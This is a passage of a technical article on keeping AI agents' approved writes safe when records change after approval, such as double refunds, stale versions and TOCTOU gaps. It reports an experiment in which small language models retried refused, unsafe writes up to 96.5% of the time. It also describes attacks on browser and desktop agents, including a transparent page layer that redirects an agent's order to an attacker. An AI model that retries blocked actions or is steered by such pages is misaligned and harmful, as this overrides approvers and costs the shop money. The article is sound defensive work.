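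In Peng and Wu's test with one waiting transfer, described earlier, a reservation refused the competing transfer immediately, while the hold made it queue first. In the purchasing test, an average of 13.8 orders that needed approval went through with their basis intact when MasuGate used reservations, compared with 4.4 when it only rechecked at the end.

Reservations did less well in the larger test. With 64 teams, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second review, though this was still better than the 7.5% with holds. Peng and Wu attribute these low figures to queues in the prototype and its database.

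A reservation works only for something that can be divided, such as money, stock or seats. It protects the support team's 80 GBP, but it can't detect that another worker has refunded the same order or that the manager has lowered the limit for a single refund, so the write still needs its other conditions.

### Checking several records in one transaction

If the order and the limit are in the same database, one transaction can check both:

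```
BEGIN;

SELECT limit_gbp FROM refund_limits
WHERE  agent = 'support' AND limit_gbp >= 80
FOR SHARE;                              -- no row: ROLLBACK

UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = true, refund_gbp = 80,
       version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 4711 AND version = 11;      -- no row: ROLLBACK

COMMIT;
```

`FOR SHARE` locks the limit so other transactions can read it but can't change it until this one ends. If the manager is already lowering the limit, PostgreSQL waits for that change to commit and then tests the new value. Since 50 is less than 80, the query returns no row and the runtime cancels the refund. The runtime takes the lock after the approval, so the lock lasts milliseconds.

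Without `FOR SHARE`, another transaction could lower the limit between the SELECT and the COMMIT. PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* warns that business rules are very difficult to enforce under Read Committed, the default isolation level, because each statement can see different data.

Refunds that depend on a shared total have to write to the same row, as the reservation above does, or lock it with `FOR UPDATE`, which only one transaction can hold at a time. A `FOR SHARE` lock is too weak, because two refunds could both hold it, read 900 GBP and go ahead. Transactions that lock several records should lock them in the same order, because otherwise each can end up waiting for the other.

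Amazon's DynamoDB database offers a similar transaction without explicit locks. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, one request can combine up to 100 writes to different items, and either all of them succeed or none does. AWS's *transact write items* describes an action called ConditionCheck, which tests an item that the transaction doesn't change. For the refund, the request would contain two actions:

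```
Update           order 4711
                 if version = 11
                 set refunded = true, version = 12

ConditionCheck   refund limit
                 if limit_gbp >= 80
```

If either condition is false, DynamoDB rejects the whole request. A request can't include two actions on the same item, so any condition on the order itself has to go into the update. All the items must be in the same AWS account and region.

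### Why a subquery isn't enough

It is tempting to put the second record into the WHERE clause and do everything in one statement. Zheng and colleagues tested this on one of the hazards that their fact check had missed, in which an agent deletes a file just as another program starts using it. References to the file are in a separate table, so they added a subquery:

```
UPDATE artifacts
SET    deleted = true
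WHERE  id = 7 AND NOT deleted
  AND  NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refs
                   WHERE artifact_id = 7);
```

They compared this with the original check and with a version that locks the file's row first. Each ran 100 times in each situation. The table shows how often the file was deleted although something still referred to it:

| Check | Reference committed before the deletion started | Reference committed while the deletion was waiting |
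|---|---|---|
| File's own row only | 100% | 100% |
| With subquery | 0% | 100% |
| Lock first, then check with subquery | 0% | 0% |

The subquery fails when the two transactions overlap in this way:

1. The other program locks the file's row and adds a reference, but hasn't committed yet.
2. The deletion starts. PostgreSQL gives it a snapshot of the database, which doesn't include the uncommitted reference.
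3. The deletion has to wait for the lock on the file's row.
4. The other program commits and releases the lock.
5. The deletion continues. Its subquery still uses the snapshot from step 2, finds no reference and deletes the file.

PostgreSQL protected the earlier SQL examples by testing the WHERE clause a second time. That test uses the new version of the row being updated but doesn't take a new snapshot of other tables.

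The repair is to take the lock in one statement and check in the next:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM artifacts WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE;
-- then the same UPDATE as above
COMMIT;
```

The second statement gets a new snapshot after the wait, so it includes the reference. The extra step raised the median time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

This works only if every program that adds references also locks the file's row and then checks that nobody has deleted the file. Anyone enforcing a rule that spans several tables therefore has to find every program that can affect it, including import scripts and administrators' tools.

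### Serializable isolation

Databases can also detect such conflicts themselves. At the *serializable* setting, committed transactions must have the same effect as if they had run one at a time. If PostgreSQL finds a pattern of reads and writes that could break this rule, it cancels one of the transactions, so developers don't have to work out in advance which records might conflict. The PostgreSQL wiki uses write skew as its first example of what the setting prevents.

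A database's "serializable" setting may not provide serializable isolation. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, requesting it before version 9.1 gave *snapshot isolation*, in which each transaction works from a fixed view of the data. Snapshot isolation allows write skew, and the wiki's remedies are explicit locks or "otherwise unnecessary writes", such as having every refund update a shared budget row so that two refunds conflict.

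Even full serializable isolation has several limits that matter for approvals:

- **Every relevant transaction has to use it.** PostgreSQL's manual suggests making it the default and adding triggers that check for transactions at other settings.
- **It doesn't extend to replicas.** A runtime that reads the refund limit from a standby copy loses the protection.
- **It covers only what the transaction itself reads.** The refund transaction starts at 10:42, so the database doesn't know what the approver saw at 10:00. The transaction still has to require version 11 and read the limit again.

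According to PostgreSQL's manual, a program that reruns a transaction that PostgreSQL has cancelled must also repeat the logic that decides what to write, which is why the database doesn't retry automatically. For an approved refund, that logic includes a person's decision. The runtime can repeat the checks and the write under the same approval, but it can't choose a new amount.

In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, serializable transactions matched the fact check on both harmful changes and safe completions. They were slower, with a median of 0.68 milliseconds, and had to retry every time the other program changed the target record. These retries could matter for a busy budget that hundreds of agents share, because the same few transactions may cancel one another repeatedly.

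### When another system holds the permission

None of these methods works if the limit or the approval is in a different system. A database can't lock a record it doesn't hold, and its serializable setting covers only its own data. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies from a certified vendor. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is preparing the order, the certificate file doesn't change, so a check on its hash still passes. Every check in the order database passes too.

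Zheng and colleagues measured what happens when a runtime checks permission with a separate service and then sends a conditional write that doesn't recheck it. In 9.1% of the 3,520 decisions, permission was withdrawn between the two steps and an unsafe write followed. Each of the eleven conditions had 320 decisions, which is also 9.1% of the total, so it seems that practically every withdrawal between the steps led to an unsafe write.

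When changes came at random times instead, unsafe writes made up at most 0.5% of attempts. The gap in that test was short because both steps ran on local equipment and together took about a third of a millisecond. A permission service reached over the internet would leave a longer gap. The risk also depends on how often permissions change and whether someone withdraws them in response to the action about to run, as a manager might after spotting a suspicious refund.

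He and Yu argue that whatever protects an outside condition must last until the write is permanent, because a check that passes but expires just before the commit protects nothing. Their prototype prevented every error in 28 test sequences and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per write. But it needs the outside system to cooperate, for example by guaranteeing that a policy won't change until the write has finished.

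### Decision tokens

A more practical form of cooperation is a *decision token*, a short-lived permit that the approval system issues for one exact action and the target checks as part of the write. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, built and tested a version of it. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. At 10:42, the runtime asks the approval system whether approval `apr-9031` is still valid.
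2. The approval system issues a signed token for a refund of 80 GBP on order 4711 at version 11. The token has a number that works only once and expires after one second.
3. The runtime sends the token with the write.
4. In one transaction, the order system checks the signature, the expiry time, the action and the version, records the number as used, and carries out the refund.

The test used a ticket system and a separate approval system. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed. Each combination ran 15 times with the same result every time:

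| What happened to the approval | Version check only | Check approval, then write | Token used with the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Withdrawn before the check | Applied | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the check | Applied | Applied | Refused |
| Withdrawn, but a new approval covers the same action | Applied | Applied | Applied |

Five language models supplied the requests, but they didn't affect the results because each had prepared its request before the approval changed. In the third row, the approval system refused to issue a token. The test didn't cover a withdrawal after the token had been issued, and the design doesn't protect against one. If the manager withdraws the approval half a second after step 2, the refund can still go through until the token expires, plus a small allowance for differences between the two systems' clocks.

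A shorter lifetime narrows that gap but causes more refusals. With 16 programs working on different tickets across two cloud machines, 96.75% of writes finished in time when tokens lasted 100 milliseconds, and all did when tokens lasted 300 milliseconds, so a second or two is more than enough for a system like this one. The runtime should request the token after the approver decides, because a token that stayed valid through a 42-minute review would have the same problem as a stale approval.

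The token should name the order's version because checking each fact separately can allow an unapproved action, even when every fact is current. Suppose one approver allows the refund at version 11. The order then moves to version 12, and a second approver allows the refund at that version but later withdraws the approval. If the runtime checks whether a valid approval exists, it finds the first one. If it then checks whether an approval names the current version, it finds the second. Both checks pass, but nobody currently approves a refund at version 12. Santos-Grueiro's design prevents this by requiring all the evidence to belong to one approval.

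### Paying the refund in two steps

So far, the order system has paid the customer itself. In many shops, a separate payment provider moves the money, and the provider has no record of order versions or refund limits. The payment also can't be part of the database transaction. If the runtime called the provider first and the database then rejected the write, the customer would already have the money.

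The runtime should therefore claim the order first and pay second:

```
Step 1   Claim the order, in one transaction
           require limit_gbp >= 80, with FOR SHARE
           UPDATE orders
           SET    refund_state = 'pending',
                  refund_approval = 'apr-9031',
                  version = version + 1
           WHERE  id = 4711 AND version = 11;

Step 2   Call the payment provider
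           refund 80 GBP, idempotency key apr-9031

Step 3   Record the result
           UPDATE orders
           SET    refund_state = 'paid', refunded = true,
                  refund_gbp = 80, version = version + 1
           WHERE  id = 4711
             AND  refund_state = 'pending'
             AND  refund_approval = 'apr-9031';
```

If the other worker has already claimed the order, the agent's claim changes no rows and the runtime never contacts the provider. The other worker's software has to follow the same procedure and not start another refund when the status is "pending".

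Step 3 checks facts instead of requiring version 12, because the customer already has the money by then and the shop must be able to record that even if someone has corrected a spelling in the meantime. If the runtime reserved part of the team's budget, it should mark the amount as spent in the same transaction.

Peng and Wu outline much the same sequence for outside services. Their system sets aside the budget, saves a record of the intended payment, calls the service with an identifier that makes repeats safe, and uses or releases the budget once the result is known. If the result is unclear, the money stays set aside. Peng and Wu leave the detailed design and testing to future work, so their figures for MasuGate don't cover this case.

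Steps 1 and 2 are separate, which leaves a gap that no condition on the order can close:

| What happens after the claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Another worker tries to refund the order through the order system | Refused |
| The manager lowers the limit to 50 GBP or withdraws the approval | The provider still pays 80 GBP |
| Someone corrects the defect flag to "not defective" | The provider still pays 80 GBP |
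| Someone issues a refund directly on the provider's website | The customer may be paid twice |
| The runtime crashes before calling the provider | The order stays "pending" and the customer has no money |
| The runtime crashes after the provider has paid | The order stays "pending" although the customer has the money |

The two crashes leave the order in the same state, so a recovery program can't tell them apart from the order alone. It has to find orders that have been "pending" too long, query the provider about `apr-9031`, and then decide whether to retry, as it would after a lost reply.

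How to handle the other changes is a business decision. The shop can treat a refund as final once it is claimed, so that a lower limit applies only to unclaimed orders. This is reasonable if step 2 normally follows within a second. After a crash, however, the recovery program might run an hour later, when the manager has had good reason to withdraw the approval. It should then check the limit and the approval again before sending a payment that the provider hasn't yet received. Either could still change in the short gap between that check and the provider's action.

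## Targets that cannot check a condition

Many targets can't compare a version token. A payment provider may have no record of order versions, and some web services ignore If-Match or don't have versions. Other records are ordinary files or can be reached only through a web page. The runtime then has to make the comparison itself, which leaves a gap before the write when the target can change. It's worth first confirming that the target can't do the check.

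### Probing the service

A server that ignores If-Match sends the same success reply as a server that compared the tags and found a match. To tell them apart, a developer can send a deliberately outdated tag to a test record:

```
GET /orders/test-1
  reply:  ETag: "5"

PUT /orders/test-1        (sets the note to "first")
If-Match: "5"
  reply:  200 OK          the order now has a new tag

PUT /orders/test-1        (sets the note to "second")
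If-Match: "5"
  reply:  412             the server compares tags
          200             the server probably ignores If-Match

GET /orders/test-1        the note should still be "first"
```

The first PUT is a control. If the server refuses it too, the cause is something other than the outdated tag, such as a missing permission. The last GET confirms that the refused write changed nothing. The outdated tag should be one that the server issued earlier, because a server might reject an invented string as malformed without comparing tags.

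The probe should use the same request method, record type and tool wrapper as the real refund, because a service may support If-Match for some requests and not others. The same sequence works if the service has a revision field instead of an ETag. A refusal shows that the server compares tags, but only competing writes can test whether it compares and writes in one step.

For a website, the equivalent test is to open the same order in two browser tabs, save a change in one, and then save a different change in the other. If the site rejects the second save because the order has changed, its form probably contains a hidden version number. In that case, the runtime can submit the form it loaded for the approver. Reloading the page first would repeat the fresh-token error.

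### Checking just before the write

If the service has no usable condition, the runtime can fall back on check-then-write:

```
def check_then_write(approval):
    current = read(approval.target)
    if current.fields != approval.fields_seen:
        return "refused"
    # the target can still change here
    return write(approval.target, approval.new_content)
```

`fields_seen` holds what the approver saw, which should be the whole order if the service returns it. Like a content hash, the comparison misses a change that someone has since reversed.

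Zheng and colleagues tested check-then-write in two ways. When they forced a change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When other programs made changes at random times, one setting had a single unsafe write out of 400, and the other 23 settings had none.

Both figures are right. In the forced test, 1,600 of the 3,520 trials (45.5%) had a harmful change. Each change came after the check had read the record, so the check could not detect it.

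In the random test, a change could land in the gap between the check and the write only by chance. In one of the busiest settings, a record changed during 74% of the 0.3-second pauses before an unconditional write, which implies about 4.5 changes a second. At that rate, the chance of a change during the roughly 0.3 milliseconds taken by the check and write is about 0.14%, so several hundred attempts should produce one unsafe write or none. Unconditional writes in the same setting were unsafe 66% of the time because they were exposed for the whole pause.

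For accidents, the random figure is the better guide, adjusted for the real length of the gap and how often the record changes. Suppose there is a 0.2-second gap between reading the order over the internet and writing to it, and the order changes once a day on average. The chance of a change in that gap is about 1 in 430,000, compared with 1 in 34 during the 42 minutes without a check.

The forced figure applies to anyone who can choose the timing. A dishonest employee who can see the runtime's read in a live log could issue another refund immediately afterwards. If this works once, it may work every time, even though changes rarely land in the gap by chance.

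Even without malice, two actions can regularly run at almost the same time. For example, if the approver's click starts both the agent's refund and an older automatic process that refunds accepted complaints, the two will run within milliseconds of each other on every order. Developers should therefore look for programs that react to the same event before relying on an estimate that assumes random timing.

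### Joining tool calls

Security researchers call this kind of gap *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. An agent reads something with one tool call and acts on it with a second, and much of the gap is often the time the model takes to process the first result.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built the TOCTOU-Bench benchmark in *Mind the Gap* to study this. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and removed prompt-injection tasks and those with only one tool call. They judged by hand that 56 of the remaining 66 tasks contained a possible gap, because an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. This count indicates how common the pattern is in ordinary agent work, but doesn't measure how often it causes failures.

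They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the user's request to discourage separate checks | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitor the sequence of tool calls for risky pairs | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
| Join risky pairs into one tool | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |

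With all three together, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, the second drop is from about eight runs to about five, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong found by hand, though it may include only the sequences that the monitor recognised.

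The shorter gap is the more useful result because, if changes arrive at random, cutting it from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds makes an accidental collision about 22 times less likely. But the joined calls, which Lilienthal and Hong describe as atomic, are atomic only from the model's side. The tool still sends the service two separate requests, one after the other, and a change can land between them.

Joining calls also doesn't remove the wait for approval, so the joined tool still needs the state the approver saw. Without it, the tool repeats the fresh-token error. The tool's code has to make the comparison, because the model no longer receives the first result before the second call.

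### Web pages and desktop programs

When an agent works through a browser, both the page and the record behind it can change before the agent clicks. Most research has dealt with the page.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real sites. All ten were vulnerable to changes in the page. In one case, a subscription pop-up appeared over the link that the agent was about to click. Three agents resisted such layout changes because they selected page elements by identity instead of screen position. But selecting the right button did not protect these three when the content changed, for example when a ticket's price rose from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent had decided to buy it for at most 600.

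Their defence records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model computes its next action. Just before the action, the software checks that record and cancels the action if it finds a relevant change. When they added this to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, none of the failures occurred. For comparison, they also tested a warning in the agent's instructions, which made no measurable difference.

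These results don't show how often the agent finished its task, because a cancelled action counted as a success for the defence. On a page with rotating advertisements or live share prices, the check could cancel nearly every action. Limiting the check to the fields that matter would reduce these false cancellations.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues tried to hit that gap by timing a page change, knowing only that the agent usually took 10 to 15 seconds. A change at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and one at a random time in 3 of 1,000. Their simplified model puts the best possible success rate at the length of the gap divided by the range of planning times:

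```
0.13 s / (15 s − 10 s) = 2.6%
```

The actual rates were about a tenth of that. An attacker with a 0.3% chance per attempt would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. One who could detect the check would need far fewer.

Desktop agents that work from screenshots have a similar problem. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's defence takes another screenshot just before the click and compares the area around the click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows. It stopped the action in all 180 trials with a visible change, such as a new window over the button. In another 45 trials, a transparent layer on the web page sent the agent's order to an attacker's address. The layer didn't change how the screen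 looked, so the defence stopped only one of these actions, and only because of an unrelated flicker.

The refund can fail unnoticed in the same way without an attacker. If the other worker refunds the order at 10:41 and the shop's page doesn't update itself, the agent's browser still shows "not refunded" at 10:42. Neither screenshots nor a record of page changes will reveal the refund, because nothing on the page has changed. The runtime has to reload the page, compare the order's details with those the approver saw, and then click. If the site passed the two-tab test, the runtime should submit the original form instead.

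The runtime can also inspect the request that the click produces. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a system that controls browser agents at this level because any change to a site's data has to reach its server as a network request. For an approved refund, the runtime could hold the request until it has confirmed its address, the order number and the amount of 80 GBP. This should catch a form that an attacker has redirected, but not a second refund of the same order.

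A complete solution for the page would need browser support. Jiang and colleagues note that browsers have no general way to check a page and act on it in one step. They propose letting an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as the identity of the button and the text beside it. The browser would click only if the page met the condition, but the shop's server would still have to check the order.

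### Files edited by coding agents

An ordinary file has no version number that the operating system compares before a write. An editing tool can do its own check, requiring either that the text it is about to replace is present or that the whole file is unchanged since the agent read it.

Suppose the shop keeps its refund settings in a file, and a manager approves an agent's proposal to raise the limit for support staff from 100 to 150 GBP:

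```
as the manager saw it           at the time of the edit
  applies_to = support            applies_to = everyone
  max_refund = 100                max_refund = 100
```

A colleague has changed the first line in the meantime. A tool that only looks for `max_refund = 100` still finds it, makes the replacement and raises the limit for everyone. Matching the old text checks only that text, so it misses changes to the lines around it. The tool should also require exactly one match, since the same line might appear under several headings.

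Checking the whole file catches the colleague's change, but also refuses the edit if an automatic formatter has only adjusted the spacing. A hash of the content is safer for this than the file's modification time, which a program can reset. The table assumes that a tool with either check rereads the file before editing it:

| Tool's check | Colleague changed the same line | Colleague changed another line | Colleague saves between the check and the write |
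|---|---|---|---|
| None; writes back the copy it read earlier | Colleague's change lost | Colleague's change lost | Colleague's change lost |
| Old text matches | Refused | Accepted, and both changes remain | Colleague's change may be lost |
| Whole file is unchanged | Refused | Refused | Colleague's change may be lost |

The last column is check-then-write again. Coding tools differ and change often, so it's worth testing the installed version. A developer can let the agent read a file, change an unrelated line in an editor, and then ask the agent for an edit. If the tool accepts the edit, it doesn't check the whole file. Repeating the test with a change to the target line shows whether the tool checks that the old text is still there. These tests can't show whether the check and the replacement happen as one indivisible step. Developers should assume they don't, unless the tool's source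 code shows a lock that all other writers respect.

Operating systems offer some indivisible file operations, but these don't check whether an existing file has changed. A program can create a file only if no file of that name exists, which works like `If-None-Match: *`. It can also write a new version under a temporary name and then rename it over the old one. On an ordinary local disk, other programs then see either the complete old file or the complete new one. But the rename doesn't compare anything, so it replaces the file whether it holds the version the manager saw or the colleague's. File locks often restrict only programs that use them, and a text editor may not.

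A filename can also point to a different file by the time the program writes to it. Jiang and colleagues describe the classic attack, in which someone waits for a program to check a file, then replaces that file with a link to another one. The usual remedy is to open the file once and do both the check and the write through that open file. This ensures that the program writes to the file it checked, but the file's content may still have changed.

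If the files are in Git, which many software projects use to track versions, there is a proper compare-and-swap. The agent edits a separate copy and commits the result, and the approver reviews the commit. The runtime then moves the shared branch:

```
git update-ref refs/heads/main <approved commit> <old commit>
```

Git moves the branch only if it still points to the old commit, which should be the one the approver compared with the agent's version. No other change made through Git can happen between the check and the move. This suits a shared repository on a server, where nobody edits the working files directly.

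Staging changes this way also gives the approver something definite to review. Rashidi's survey describes YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes and keeps snapshots so that people can correct mistakes. Applying the staged changes still requires checking that the target is unchanged.

### Sending every write through one gateway

If the target can't make the comparison and the write indivisible, the shop can put a program in front of it that does. This *gateway* handles all writes to the order, one at a time:

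```
with lock("orders/4711"):
    current = service.read("/orders/4711")
    if current.fields != approval.fields_seen:
        return "refused"
    return service.write("/orders/4711", approval.new_content)
```

The other worker has to wait for the same lock before issuing its refund, so the refund can't happen between the read and the write. This lock is normally held only for the time two requests take, rather than through the whole approval.

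As with the lock on file deletions in the previous section, the protection disappears if anyone can write to the service without using the gateway. For the refund, someone could bypass it through the service's own website, an old import script, or an administrator's account.

Telling the agent to use the gateway or giving it a list of forbidden commands is therefore not enough. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A coding agent can also avoid its editing tool's checks by changing a file from the command line. Only the gateway should hold a password or key that permits writes, and everyone else should have read-only access. Comparing the service's change history with the gateway's log will reveal any writer that still bypasses the gateway.

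Sometimes the shop can't control every writer. For example, customers may be able to correct their own addresses, and the company that runs the service may make changes. The gateway can still protect the refund if these writers can't change the facts the refund depends on, and if its own write changes only the refund fields. But the gateway can't guarantee that a return is still valid if customers can cancel it directly on the website.

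If the reply to a write is lost, the gateway should hold the lock until it knows the outcome, because the write may still be on the way and could arrive after another program's check. An expiry time on the lock would undermine this. A gateway that stalls and then resumes could send its write after the lock has passed to another program, and the service cannot reject that write.

### When a person should act directly

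Having a person issue the refund still leaves a gap between the check and the write. Someone who reloads the order, reads it and clicks ten seconds later leaves a longer gap than software that takes 0.2 seconds. If the order changes once a day, the chance that it changes during the gap is about 1 in 8,600 for the person and 1 in 430,000 for the software. The software's check is the better choice for routine refunds where it can read every relevant field and only accidents are a concern.

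A person is better at noticing things that the software doesn't compare, such as a new note about fraud or a pop-up that covers the button. The person also decides on the basis of the current page instead of one from 42 minutes ago. The shop should therefore require a person to act when the target can't check a condition, the action can't be undone, and at least one of these is true:

- The software can't reliably read all the facts that matter.
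- Someone has both a reason to interfere and a way to time a change.
- Other programs often act on the same record at the same moment, and the shop can't make them use a gateway.

In the second and third cases, a person helps only if they can also stop the competing writes, for example by freezing the order or phoning the payment provider before sending the money. If they can't, the action should wait until somebody can.

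The agent can still fill in the amount, link to the order and list what to check, but it shouldn't be able to submit the action. The person submitting it should open the order itself rather than rely on the agent's summary, because the order may have changed since the summary was written.

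## What to do when the write is refused

At 10:42 the order system answers the agent's write with 412, because the other worker's refund has moved the order to version 12. http.dev's *If-Match* gives the usual advice for this reply: fetch the current version, apply the change to it and send it with the new tag. Repeating the old request with the old tag is pointless, since it fails every time. A runtime that follows the advice automatically does this:

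```
10:42:00  PUT /orders/4711   If-Match: "11"
            reply:  412 Precondition Failed

10:42:01  GET /orders/4711
            reply:  ETag: "12"    (already refunded)

10:42:01  PUT /orders/4711   If-Match: "12"
            reply:  200 OK        (customer now has 160 GBP)
```

No step breaks the HTTP standard, and the version check works both times. But the last write changes version 12, which the approver never saw, so the refusal only delays the double payment by a second. The advice works for a person editing an article, who reads the new text and decides again what to change, but the runtime can't make that decision for the approver when it reapplies the refund.

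Automatic retries are reasonable for work that nobody has approved yet. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes STORM, a system in which several coding agents share one set of files. STORM rejects an edit if the file, or any other file the agent has read, has changed since the agent read it. The agent receives the current content, the differences and a list of the other outdated files, and tries again. A manager agent reviews the edits before committing them, so a retry changes only a draft. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 code repositories, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each repository's tests, compared with 63.8% when agents worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards, though other parts of the design may explain some of that gain.

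Before responding to a refusal, the runtime should rule out two false alarms. First, an earlier attempt may have succeeded but its reply got lost, which the runtime can detect using the approval identifier. Second, the tag may have changed although the order didn't. According to http.dev, servers behind a load balancer may each generate their own tags, so a write can fail depending on which server answered the read. If the response with the new tag still gives the order's own version number as 11, the order is still in the state the approver saw, and the runtime can resend the write with that tag.

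### Four permissible responses

| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the action | It no longer has a purpose, or a rule now forbids it | Another worker has already refunded the item |
| Ask again | The action may still be right, but the approver hasn't seen the current state | Someone has added a note to the order |
| Continue | The approver accepted a list of conditions in advance, and all of them still hold | Someone has corrected the customer's name |
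| Make a new proposal | The task now calls for a different action | The item cost 60 GBP, not 80 GBP |

If the runtime uses Lyu and colleagues' four outcomes, BLOCK normally leads to the first response and REPLAN to the last. KEEP and REFRESH let the runtime continue if the approver agreed to the conditions. The shop in the example can't use "continue" for refunds because it chose to require the exact version of the order.

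If the action is abandoned, the approver still needs to know, or they will believe that the agent's refund went through. Some refusals are temporary. The team budget in Peng and Wu's example covers a rolling period, so a transfer that the recheck refuses today may fit within the limit later, but only a new check can confirm that.

If the runtime asks again, the new approval gets its own identifier and version. The runtime shouldn't write "12" into the old record, because that would attribute to the approver a decision nobody made. A version check still allows a write that has been approved again. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* reports a controlled test in which a dispatcher (the program that carries out approved writes) checked revisions. It blocked all 160 writes whose target had changed and applied all 100 that had received a second approval for the new revision. The test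 used prepared approvals, so it doesn't show how carefully people review a second request.

The second request may also have to go to somebody else. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below US$5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. If the claim went back to its first approver, the new approval would be up to date but would come from someone without the authority to give it. The runtime therefore has to work out who may approve the action in its current state.

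A new proposal needs a new approval even if it looks more modest. An approver who allowed 80 GBP hasn't necessarily allowed 60 GBP, since the lower price might mean the order lists the wrong item. If the shop wants to avoid asking again, the original request can specify a range, such as "up to 80 GBP, depending on the recorded price".

### What the second request should show

The easiest way to ask again is to show the original screen with fresh data. But an approver who remembers allowing this refund two minutes ago may assume that the first click didn't register, and click again. The second request should therefore explain why it exists, what has changed since the first approval, and whether the action would now have a different effect:

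```
REFUND FOR ORDER 4711: THE ORDER HAS CHANGED

You allowed a refund of 80 GBP at 10:40.
The agent's refund has not been paid.

Changed since the version you saw
  Refunded:       no  ->  yes, 80 GBP
                  at 10:41 by another support worker

Effect of allowing it
                             then        now
  This refund                80 GBP      80 GBP
  Customer's total refund    80 GBP      160 GBP

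[Do not refund]     [Refund a further 80 GBP]
```

The runtime could abandon this refund automatically, but the shop might want a person to decide, because the other worker's refund could have been for a second defective item.

The agent's write is identical in both columns, so comparing only the two requests would show no change. The runtime must calculate the effect from the current order. If the change to the order had been a corrected name, both lines under "Effect" would be the same as before, and the approver could decide in a few seconds. The full order should still be available below the comparison, especially if a different person answers the second request.

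The runtime can list the changes only if it stored what the approver saw at 10:40, because the tag "11" shows only that something has changed. It should take the changes from the records, not from the agent's description of them. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent condenses three separate exceptions to an insurer's guidelines into "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy based on that summary. A senior underwriter later reviews all three exceptions and approves, but an inspection then finds a fourth. If the second request again said only "one material issue", it would not show the new exception.

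Better information does help people reject bad requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on actions that are allowed individually but together produce a forbidden result. Each type of display had 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% |
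| Log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Display of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The last two displays contained the same facts. After adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and it is unclear whether the arrangement helped further.

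Even with the best display, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If approvers did equally badly with refunds, about 24 of every 100 double payments stopped by the version check would go through when approval was requested again, or 55 with a conventional prompt. The check on version 12 can't prevent this, because the approver has now approved version 12. These rates come from a different task, but they are a good reason for the runtime to abandon plainly forbidden actions itself instead of asking a person.

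### What models do after a refusal

The runtime also has to decide what to tell the agent. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small language models and 1,839 refusals. Every refusal followed a harmful change, so repeating the write was never safe. The table shows how often each model tried anyway, depending on what it had been told:

| Notice to the model | All | Gemma4-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B |
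|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a lagging copy of the record | 48.2% | 43.3% | 96.5% | 21.8% | 26.9% |
| The version changed, with the true current state | 26.6% | 9.8% | 86.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| A precondition failed, with the true current state | 5.2% | 6.0% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Which precondition failed, and the value found | 1.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A lagging copy may still show the record as it was before, so retrying seems sensible. The models did worst when someone had already completed the action but the copy didn't show it yet, as with the other worker's refund. In those cases they retried 81.9% of the time, compared with 1.9% when they were told which precondition had failed.

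Reporting the true state greatly reduced retries for three of the models but only slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, which still retried 86.7% of the time. That model mostly stopped retrying when the notice described the problem as a failed precondition. A message that mentions only a version change may suggest a technical obstacle that another attempt can overcome.

The first two steps down the table are more certain than the last. Naming the precondition reduced retries by 3.6 points (interval 1.3 to 5.9), but Zheng and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest difference that mattered was five points. They also added the second notice only after the first run. A more important limitation is that retrying was never right in the experiment, so a model that always gave up would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether a specific notice also discourages agents from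 making a new proposal when one would help.

For the refund, the notice could read: "Refund not carried out. Failed condition: order not yet refunded. Current value: refunded, 80 GBP, 10:41. Approval apr-9031 is closed." Being this specific has no drawback, provided the agent is allowed to see the value.

#### Why enforcement stays outside the model

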